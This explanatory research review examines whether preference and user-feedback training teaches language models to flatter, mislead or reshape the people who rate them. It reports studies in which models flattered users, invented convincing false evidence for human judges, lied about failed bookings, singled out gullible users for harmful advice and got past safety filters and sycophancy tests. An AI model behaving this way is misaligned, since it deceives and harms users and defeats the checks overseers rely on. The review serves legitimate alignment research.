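A fixed reward model rules out only the effects that occur after the annotator has chosen. An answer can still change her before she rates it, in the minute she might take to read it. Praise may put her in a better mood. A confident tone may convince her of something false, as probably happened to the crowd workers who picked persuasive answers endorsing misconceptions in the 2023 sycophancy study. The reward model can then learn which kinds of text have these effects and reward them when no annotator is present.

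*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests that because annotators judge an answer after reading it, RLHF may lead a model to win them over by any means available, such as flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out. On this account, flattery is a very brief form of user-shaping. The account is plausible but untested, because none of the preference studies described earlier measured raters' moods. Training can reward a good mood that lasts a minute far more easily than a dependence that takes months to build.

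Sycophancy also requires a model to adapt to the individual. To agree with the baker, it has to infer what he thinks, just as a model that fosters dependence has to infer who is likely to rely on it. If training can teach the first skill, it may be able to teach the second. In simulations, Williams and colleagues found that models learned to single out the 2% of users who were easy to exploit.

But a model can detect an opinion the baker has just typed much more easily than a disposition to become dependent. It may not even be trying to please him when it responds to that opinion, since models deferred to users about as much when the user would never see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also found that most models shifted their answers nearly as much when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool itself returned it, which again suggests that models treat what users say as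 evidence.

The remaining argument for a difference of degree is that repeated agreement may change people by itself. If so, a model trained only to please would make its users more certain or more dependent, even though training never rewarded it for that. Researchers have tested parts of this claim on people.

### What agreement does to people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) begins with a mathematical argument. Suppose the baker's cakes are selling badly, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that the price is to blame and a 40% chance that it is the recipe. He mentions one of these explanations to the model, which replies with examples that fit it. If he treats the examples as unbiased evidence, he becomes more confident in whichever explanation he mentioned.

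Now imagine a thousand such bakers, of whom 600 mention the price and 400 the recipe. After enough replies, all of them are nearly certain. Their average belief hasn't moved, since 60% of them are sure it is the price and 40% are sure it is the recipe. But if the price is really to blame, 400 bakers are now certain of something false. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result:

average of P(hypothesis after the example) = P(hypothesis before it)

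The average covers both the users, who each name a hypothesis in proportion to how likely they think it is, and the examples the model gives them. Across all users, each kind of example turns up exactly as often as their beliefs lead them to expect, so on average they learn nothing. The result doesn't require wishful thinking, because even a perfectly logical user would go wrong if he didn't know that the model had chosen its examples to fit what he said.

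To test this, the researchers asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them new sequences. When these were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the model was instructed to give sequences that fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% found it. Participants did no better when the model had no instructions about which sequences to choose, with 5.9% finding the rule.

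Confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale with the fitted sequences and by 5.4 with the uninstructed model, but fell by 56.8 with the random sequences. The random group's figure is less reliable because 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of the fitted-sequence group.

Praise was apparently not the cause. When the model was instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the uninstructed model. The choice of examples seems to have misled people, but even with sequences that contradicted their guess, only 14.1% found the rule, and the difference from sequences that fit the guess could be chance. Batista and Griffiths don't claim that preference training taught GPT-5.1 to confirm guesses, since it may have treated a guess as a request for supporting examples. They report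 participants' beliefs but not their ratings of the model.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both beliefs and ratings, on a subject closer to the baker's. In its live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. According to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers sought ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly so that beliefs could shift. The endorsing model approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did in tests from March to August 2025.

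Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Reading a single endorsing reply had larger effects than the live conversation. In the second experiment, believing that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

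People also preferred the endorsing replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality across the three experiments, and in the live experiment they said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. The live experiment's gap in quality ratings was 0.46 points, and its margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. By the earlier formula, about 340 conversations, half of them with endorsement, would be enough to put a gap of that size three standard errors from zero.

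That signal is hardly faint, but the comparison exaggerates it. The experiment compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply. The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In ordinary use, a model's possible replies to the same message differ less than endorsement and disapproval do.

Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study in which Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern. Short conversations with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated its replies more highly.

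These experiments support the claim that agreement changes people without any long-range credit assignment, but they are much weaker evidence about dependence. Each person in the study by Cheng and colleagues had one conversation or read one reply, and saying that you would use a model again does not show that you are unable to decide without it.

The results also don't show whether ratings rose because the model had changed people's views. Participants may have just enjoyed hearing that they were right, or the model may have convinced them, which then made its advice look sound. The second explanation would make sycophancy a real case of user-shaping, but participants reported their beliefs and ratings together at the end, so the data fit both explanations. A better test would first change people's view of the conflict by some other means, then ask them to rate the same reply.

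### Do users reward conversations that may change them?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, using an automated tool that kept the raw text private. The tool looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values.

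In a pattern that resembles the baker's, some users asked the model for the exact wording of romantic messages, over conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges. They appeared to send what it wrote, then came straight back for the next instruction. A few people later regretted sending messages the model had drafted, and the researchers quote the phrase "it wasn't me". If a user gave a thumbs up before regretting the message, that rating would still count as a success.

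In the feedback users submitted, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms had thumbs-up rates above the baseline in each of the three categories: beliefs, values and actions. The reward gap for such conversations therefore appears to be positive, and a model trained on these ratings could learn from it.

What it would learn is less clear. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because one can seldom tell from a transcript whether a person changed. Someone who asks for a ready-made message and gets one has good reason to click thumbs up, even if they already depended on the model before the conversation. The flagged conversations were also more common in personal areas such as relationships. If people rate help with those more generously than help with code, part of the gap in ratings is not due to influence.

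The severe cases are also rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. If such a conversation raised the chance of a thumbs up by five percentage points (an invented figure), establishing the effect would take about 900,000 rated conversations by the earlier formula. A popular service could collect that many, and milder cases would need fewer if they were more common and had a similar effect.

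Moderate and severe cases became more frequent in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Training may have amplified them, but the kind of people who send feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust the model more. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

*Who's in Charge?* also reports that, on artificial prompts, a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, and didn't reliably discourage such answers. "Check with me before you answer the next one" might score well because it sounds helpful. A chat model trained with a fixed reward model could then learn to write it in every conversation and make many bakers dependent, without their dependence ever affecting its reward.

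### Side effect or learned strategy?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines a system as influencing people if their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had taken no action. The system has an incentive to influence them only if every strategy that maximises its reward does so. A model can therefore change people a great deal even if nothing in its training favours the change. Krueger and colleagues wouldn't want to prevent every such change, since people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

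A model might offer to check the baker's next decision because readers find such offers friendly, in which case his dependence is a side effect. Or training might have reinforced the offer because dependent users give better ratings later. To find out which explanation is right, a developer would have to remove the effect of his dependence on the later reward, then see whether the offers continue.

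Krueger and colleagues tried a method that could serve this purpose, training several agents at once and moving them between copies of the environment, so that when one agent gave up reward now for a larger reward later, another agent collected the later reward. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of ordinary short-sighted training in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. For a chat model, a developer could train several models separately and give each user a different one in every conversation. If the offers then became rarer, the later ratings had probably been sustaining them. If the offers stayed as common, their immediate appeal would be enough to explain them.

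None of the experiments on people includes such a test, and the side effect is enough to explain their results. The skeptic can accept all of them, because he doubts only that training can detect a reward that comes from changing someone, and the side effect doesn't require that. The side effect can still do serious harm, but only through replies that please people now. A model that had learned a strategy could also displease the baker today, for instance by making him doubt his own judgement, because that would make him rely on the model more next month.

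## What do models learn when they can influence the person who rates them?

A model would have to train for months on ratings from the same people to learn to make the baker dependent. Most of the published evidence is about people, or programs simulating people, reacting to a reply they have just read. Even then, the model can influence the rater before they give a rating.

### Training on users' clicks

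On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

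The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Training can make a model agree more often when the reward for accuracy weakens, even if users like agreement no more than before. In an earlier example, agreement added 0.24 points to an answer's score and accuracy added 0.40, so training at β = 10 reduced the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 8%. If an update halved the reward for accuracy and left the reward for agreement unchanged, agreement would add 0.04 points more than accuracy, and the same training would raise the share from 30% to 39%.

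OpenAI has not published how strongly the clicks favoured agreement, so nobody outside the company can tell how faint the signal was. The signal was probably noisy, since people click for many reasons, but it came with hardly any delay. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. The same update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI released no comparison between versions with and without the new reward.

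Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and the company followed the users' judgment. This is the selection between whole models described earlier.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future. This might discourage flattery that people tire of, but it might also reward a model for changing users gradually, which a short-term reward would miss. Neither post reports whether the update changed what users believed or wanted, so the episode is evidence about models pleasing users rather than changing them.

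Meta has published more detail about a similar effort in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 partly on the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message. Users leave one on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and then trained three models, giving its score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each model answered at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the model trained with a weight of 0, the one with 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts. The one with 0.3 received 28% more, which raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%.

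The trained models became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies from the model that ignored hearts, 2.0% from the second model and 2.8% from the third. In one conversation, the third model kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Messages containing "bye" in the training data had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The researchers had checked beforehand that their reward model didn't favour long replies, and reply length barely changed.

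Doubling the rate of hearts from 0.1% to 0.2% adds a tenth of a percentage point, and the behaviour appears in fewer than one message in a hundred. By the earlier formula, allowing for the wider spread of ratings among messages with "bye", it would take about 2.5 million messages to put that effect three standard errors from zero. Collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. A large service can therefore learn from a signal that is faint, noisy and rare, as long as the feature is visible in the reply that people react to.

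The goodbyes may not have caused the extra hearts, though. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. Saying goodbye to someone who hasn't finished might not produce a heart, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether it did. The extra hearts may have come from the cheerful tone instead. Training on users' reactions can therefore teach habits that accompany good ratings without causing them.

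The researchers chose hearts as their signal partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, which can give the skeptic some comfort. But they caution that long-term outcomes, such as whether a user returns, can be much harder to predict from replies. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where gradual influence would matter most, but the study didn't measure whether the users changed.

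### Misleading people who have little time

A careful judge usually has to believe something false before approving a wrong answer. Misleading a judge is therefore closer to user-shaping than praise is, even if the false belief lasts only a few minutes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models better at misleading judges.

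In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The judges didn't know whether the output came from a model before or after RLHF.

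The researchers did not use the judges' verdicts to train the models. For the reading task, they trained one model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to users' comparisons on the website Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

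| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers the judges approved (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers the judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the others, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

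The reading results have since drawn serious criticism from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story, so they could score how persuasive an argument sounded but could not check it. The chat model saw only the opening of each story during training, and in about 86–88% of cases that opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they re-ran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

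Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the reward model and the chat model, and had the chat model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When the chat model could find the correct answer, being right was evidently a better way to earn reward than being persuasive.

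The critics also tested the newer model without restoring the missing text. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model showed no reward hacking as they defined it. The effect disappeared while the text was still missing, which fits poorly with their claim that the missing text accounts for all of the original effect. Their definition is also narrow, because a model that earns more reward without becoming more accurate might still be misleading people, and they didn't repeat the study with human judges.

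In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers reply that cutting off long texts is common practice. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but it makes the result depend on raters who can't check the answer. The setup also resembles the WebGPT comparisons, where the reward model learned length because it could learn little else.

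The programming result holds up better. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result is still poor evidence about faint preferences, because the model learned from a strong signal that rewarded the wrong thing. The reward was immediate and had no noise, and passing the two tests made the difference between full reward and none.

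### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Unlike the other studies, the experiments by Williams and colleagues let the model read about a user's background before replying. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs. In each iteration, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

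| Setting | Turns | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about an action | 2 | Having done something harmful and enjoyed it | To nudge the user into doing it |
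| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been safety trained and behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of its advice about actions. It learned the harmful behaviours within a few iterations, as did Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. This weakens the argument that a well-behaved model will never try harmful behaviour that training could reinforce. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO was good at finding small changes to harmless replies that raised the reward. A slightly more indulgent answer to a gambler is much more common than open encouragement, and once training has made such answers normal, even more indulgent ones are no longer rare.

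The signal in these experiments was strong and nearly free of noise. Instead of drawing one rating at random, the researchers took the simulated user's probabilities for all ten ratings and averaged them. Keeping only the best and worst conversations sharpened the contrast further. There was also little delay, since the longest conversations had two turns. (Exploratory runs with up to ten steps didn't produce noticeably more harm.)

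Only the advice setting clearly required the user to change before the model got a better rating. Someone wondering whether to try smoking had to try it, enjoy it, and then rate a later reply more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This is user-shaping with the reward delayed by one turn, although the researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to reliably lead to better ratings.

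### A rare signal can still be strong

In one version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice, but a minority were "gameable": harmful replies could win their approval. Even when gameable users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating the others properly. It could identify the gameable users because their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

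The signal was rare because few users produced it. It wasn't faint, because those users consistently gave much better ratings to harmful replies. The table compares the earlier example of a susceptible 2% with two weaker signals, again assuming that the model behaves this way in half the relevant conversations and can recognise the users concerned:

| Effect on the chance of a thumbs up | Who responds | Average effect across all users | Conversations needed |
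|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 2% of users | 1 point | 1,800 |
| 1 percentage point | Everyone | 1 point | 90,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 2% of users | 0.02 points | 4.5 million |

The first two rows have the same average effect, but the concentrated one can be detected with a fiftieth as many conversations. A skeptic who looks only at the average would overestimate how well the honest majority protects everyone else. Williams and colleagues didn't test a case like the third row, so their result doesn't weaken the skeptic's argument from faintness.

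Their method may also have given the gameable users more weight in training than their 2% share suggests. The thumbs-up examples came from the top sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%. If the researchers chose these from all users together, and the gameable users gave the most extreme ratings, those users could have supplied nearly a third of the examples. Ordinary training on every rating would not increase their share in this way.

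The model could learn to target gameable users without a description of them as gullible. In another test, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the users' opening messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out who was gameable from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. Half the users in these tests were gameable, so the tests don't establish how well a model would find gameable users if they were a hidden 2%.

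### Safeguards that helped partly or made detection harder

Safety measures worked less well than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in public datasets of safe and unsafe replies had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the therapy and political settings the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

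In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage the booking instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This closely resembles the case of the hiker and the spa. The filter missed much of this behaviour, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

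Standard tests also missed the change. The researchers gave the trained models two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study and a test for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not change, as expected for a behaviour that appears only with certain people. Adding safety data improved the scores in some cases but did not remove the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A developer could therefore conclude from a sycophancy test that a model is safe when it has learned to exploit a few users.

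The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included a plan to manipulate him for his own benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the reply, so the text may not be evidence of a strategy, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

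### How much can simulated users establish?

A language model told to play a gullible gambler behaves more consistently than a real one. A real gambler might click by accident, come back the next day angry about their losses, or hear from a friend that the advice was terrible, all of which would make the training signal fainter and noisier. In the booking experiments, the tool failed every time, so the model got far more practice at hiding failure than it would have with a working service.

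Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated users only have to resemble a small minority of real people, because the model learned to exploit a minority that small. That answers the objection that most people wouldn't approve of such replies, but the simulated users must also reward those replies about as strongly as the real minority would. If harmful replies raised the chance of a thumbs up by six percentage points instead of fifty among a recognisable 2% of users, training would need about 125,000 conversations rather than 1,800. A popular service could collect that many, but a short experiment couldn't.

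Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen's team as evidence from real people, but Carroll, a lead author with Williams, later co-wrote the critique of that study. Williams and colleagues also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because those platforms also differ from others in who uses them and why.

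A similar pattern appeared when El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models behaved this way even when explicitly instructed to be truthful.

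These results fit the idea that a modest gain in approval can come with a much larger change in behaviour. The behaviour may still be uncommon despite the large percentages, because a rise in disinformation from 1% of posts to just under 3% would be a 188.6% increase. The figures also don't establish that the falsehoods won the audience over. The audience might have responded to a livelier style that the falsehoods accompanied, much as goodbyes accompanied hearts at Meta.

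A simulation could test the skeptic's argument more directly by weakening the reward. Researchers could repeat the therapy experiment with random ratings mixed in, and shrink the advantage of harmful replies with each run until the model stopped learning to give them. They could then compare the smallest advantage the model learned from with the effect of such replies on real users' ratings. This would show whether real feedback is strong enough for a model to learn the behaviour.

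## Can a reward at the end of a conversation teach influence spread over many turns?

The skeptic expects slow influence to become harder to learn as conversations get longer, if each conversation gets only one score. Williams and colleagues came close to testing this when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, in addition to their main experiments with one or two. Training became unstable, and the models did not become significantly more harmful than those trained on short conversations.

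The researchers attribute this to their training method, which they consider too weak to optimise well over long conversations. It marked every reply in the best-rated conversations as good and every reply in the worst-rated ones as bad. If one reply out of ten persuaded the user, the other nine were also marked good. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

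Their explanation is plausible, but harmful replies already earned high ratings within a turn or two, so a slower strategy may have had little to add. The researchers report no figures for the longer runs, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. The result fits the skeptic's prediction but is weak evidence for it.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, reports that general RLHF methods often helped little over several turns and sometimes did harm. But most RLHF scores single replies, so this finding is weak evidence about rewards for whole conversations.

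### Comparing finished conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Lang and colleagues trained a language model on comparisons between finished conversations. They argue that a judge often can't evaluate a reply without seeing what follows. A clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the user's response lets the model give a better one. A car dealer's excessive opening price may look like a mistake when it is the first step towards a better sale.

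The method estimates, for each possible reply, the chance that the finished conversation will beat one from a competing policy. Suppose the dealer's conversations win 60% of comparisons when he opens with a high price and 50% when he doesn't. Training then makes him more likely to open with a high price, even if every judge dislikes that turn when reading it alone.

In one test, the model taught a simulated student, and the comparisons followed written criteria for effective learning. Training on whole conversations worked significantly better than training on single turns. In the car-dealer test, training on comparisons worked about as well as training directly on the sale price.

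Both tasks require the model to affect the other party, since the student has to learn something and the buyer has to accept a price. A preference expressed only at the end can therefore teach a model to steer a simulated partner over several turns. But in both tasks, the preference was based on the result of that steering. By contrast, when the hiker rates her conversation, a remark about her tiredness is only one small influence among many on her rating.

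### Working out which turn helped

Other researchers try to give each turn its own share of the credit. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the alternatives. GRPO normally gives every turn the advantage of the whole conversation. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, calculate a separate one for each turn:

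credit for turn k = Aₖ + αAₖ₊₁ + α²Aₖ₊₂ + … + α^(K−k) A_final

Each A is an advantage, K is the number of turns, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit for later results. If α is 0.9, a remark in the first of ten turns receives 39% of the advantage from the final outcome.

One experiment tested this on trivia questions, with the model searching Wikipedia in the first turn and answering in the second. When only a correct answer was rewarded, the trained model got 0% right and no longer made working searches. Accuracy rose to 33% when training also rewarded good searches but combined all the rewards into one score, and to 50% when it calculated the credit separately for each turn. These last two versions used the same kinds of reward, so the difference between them comes mainly from how training divided the credit.

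This version of the method is impractical for long conversations because it compares several alternatives at every turn. With eight alternatives per turn, ten turns would require 8⁹ conversations, or about 134 million, for a single starting question. It also has to return to the same point in a conversation repeatedly, which is impossible with a live user. The researchers therefore also used PPO with a critic, which doesn't need several alternatives from the same point. Rewarding each turn again worked better than rewarding only the end.

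A critic still misplaces some of the credit. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined a search agent's mistakes during PPO training, such as malformed commands and repeated searches. About 29% of the tokens in these mistakes received positive credit. The mistakes still became less common during training, so the misplaced credit didn't stop the model from learning. Reversing it raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 50.2%.

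### Learning from the user's next message

Users often show whether a reply helped before they rate anything. A customer who writes "that worked" probably got a good instruction, and one who asks what the model meant probably got an unclear one. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used such reactions to train customer-service agents. The agents talked to a simulated user and made changes in a database. Each conversation received a reward of 1 if the task ended correctly and 0 if it didn't.

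The researchers added a score for everything the agent did between one user message and the next. The score was +1 if the user then confirmed something, closed the conversation or supplied information the agent had asked for. It was −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged the proposal or changed their goal, and 0 if the response was vague. The method compares this score with those from other attempts that reached the same turn, then adds the result to the credit from the final outcome:

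credit for a turn = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

The reactions raised the average success rate over nine groups of tasks and three training runs from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The largest gains were in telecom support, where users carry out steps on their own devices and then report whether the steps worked.

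To check that the content of the reactions mattered, the researchers repeated the training of the smaller model with altered reactions:

| Reactions used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Correct | 39.4% |
| Moved by one turn | 33.9% |
| Made randomly positive or negative | 32.7% |
| Reversed | 15.1% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be due to chance. But random reactions removed the benefit and reversed ones did great damage, so the method depends on attaching the right reaction to the right turn.

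The user's reactions also help when the model can learn nothing from the final outcome. Training compared groups of attempts at the same task, and in 39% of the smaller model's groups, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. The outcome gave no reason to prefer one attempt over another in these groups, but the user's reactions often differed.

This method could reward or penalise influence on the hiker. If she answers the remark about her tiredness with "yes, it's been an awful week", the remark could get credit because she confirmed it. If she then drops the hike for a spa, the method counts that as a changed goal and penalises the suggestion. A developer who scored changed goals as progress would reward it instead. Either way, only her next message counts, so a remark that first affects her five turns later gets no credit from reactions.

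The experiment also made the user's reactions easier to interpret than they would be in practice. The simulated user privately labelled each of its own messages, for example as a confirmation or a challenge, and the method used those labels. With real users, a developer would have to infer the labels from the text.

### Rewarding a change in mood

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on a simulated user's emotional state. The user has two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model, and the simulator updates both after every reply. The conversation lasts at most eight turns, and the final reward depends on how far the scores have moved towards a good or bad outcome that the researchers defined in advance.

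Most of the 2,009 training scenarios reward changes that a user would probably welcome, such as feeling calmer after bad news or regaining trust after the model makes a mistake. In about a quarter, the model starts a conversation with a stranger and tries to build rapport. These scenarios come closest to teaching a model to win people over.

To divide the credit, the researchers calculate how much each reply improved the user's state:

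improvement = (fall in negative emotion + rise in relationship score) / 200

credit for a turn = conversation advantage + 15 × (improvement − average improvement per turn)

Suppose the model has lost a customer's booking. Its first reply lowers his negative emotion by 10 points and raises the relationship score by 10, which counts as an improvement of 0.10. The second reply changes nothing, and the third is flippant and raises his negative emotion by 10, which counts as an improvement of −0.05. If the whole conversation has an advantage of 0.5, the three turns get credits of 1.75, 0.25 and −0.5. Training then discourages the flippant reply even though the conversation went better than most.

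The studies by Wei, Zhao and Zhu and their colleagues each compared a reward only at the end with a version that also used information from individual turns:

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Reward only at the end | With turn-level information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia in two turns, correct answers | 5–16%, depending on the version | 0% | 50% |
| Customer service, 8-billion-parameter model, success rate | 22.7% | 34.7% | 40.6% |
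| Customer service, 14-billion-parameter model, success rate | 25.4% | 42.5% | 52.7% |
| Emotional conversations, score from −100 to +100 | −22.4 | −4.9 | +22.4 |

The end reward failed in the shortest task but improved results in the longer ones, so the number of turns alone doesn't determine whether it works. In the emotional conversations, it produced 17.5 points of the 44.8-point gain before progress stalled. In the rapport scenarios, the score rose from 14.6 to 22.6 with the end reward alone and to 37.8 with turn-level credit. This is evidence against a strong version of the skeptic's argument, that a single score can't teach a model to change someone gradually.

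The trained model's score also rose from −23.7 to +16.6 with a simulator it hadn't been trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one simulated user. Over 4,000 human judgements broadly supported the simulators' ranking of existing models, but the judgements didn't cover the newly trained ones. Nobody measured whether those new models could improve a real person's mood or win their trust.

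These researchers weren't trying to create models that reshape their users, but their methods for assigning credit would work the same way for harmful influence, because they make whatever behaviour is rewarded more likely. The size of the reward doesn't carry over, though. In customer service, the reward reliably showed whether the agent had completed the task, and in the emotional conversations it directly measured the change in the user, whereas the hiker's thumbs up gives no reliable sign of a completed task and no direct measure of how the hiker changed.

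### Training on persuasion and engagement

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on persuasion and four other kinds of task, such as planning travel. The training data included 378 persuasion tasks. In these, a simulated user held an opposing view, and the model had up to 16 turns to earn reward by changing the user's attitude.

An untrained model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.40 for persuasion, where a higher score means a larger change in attitude. Trained versions scored between 0.45 and 0.58, depending on how the researchers calculated the reward. This suggests the models learned to persuade the simulated user, but the test had only 42 tasks. The trained models had also imitated conversations by GPT-4o before reinforcement learning, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters scored 0.53, as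 did GPT-4o-mini, while the larger GPT-4o scored only 0.38. The test may therefore measure what convinces one simulated user more than a general ability to persuade.

UserRL also complicates the case for turn-level credit. Its best overall results came from giving every turn equal credit and scoring the conversation as a whole. Several ways of dividing credit between turns made no consistent difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trivia results, because the whole-conversation score already added up the progress at each turn. The researchers also say their rules for dividing credit were crude.

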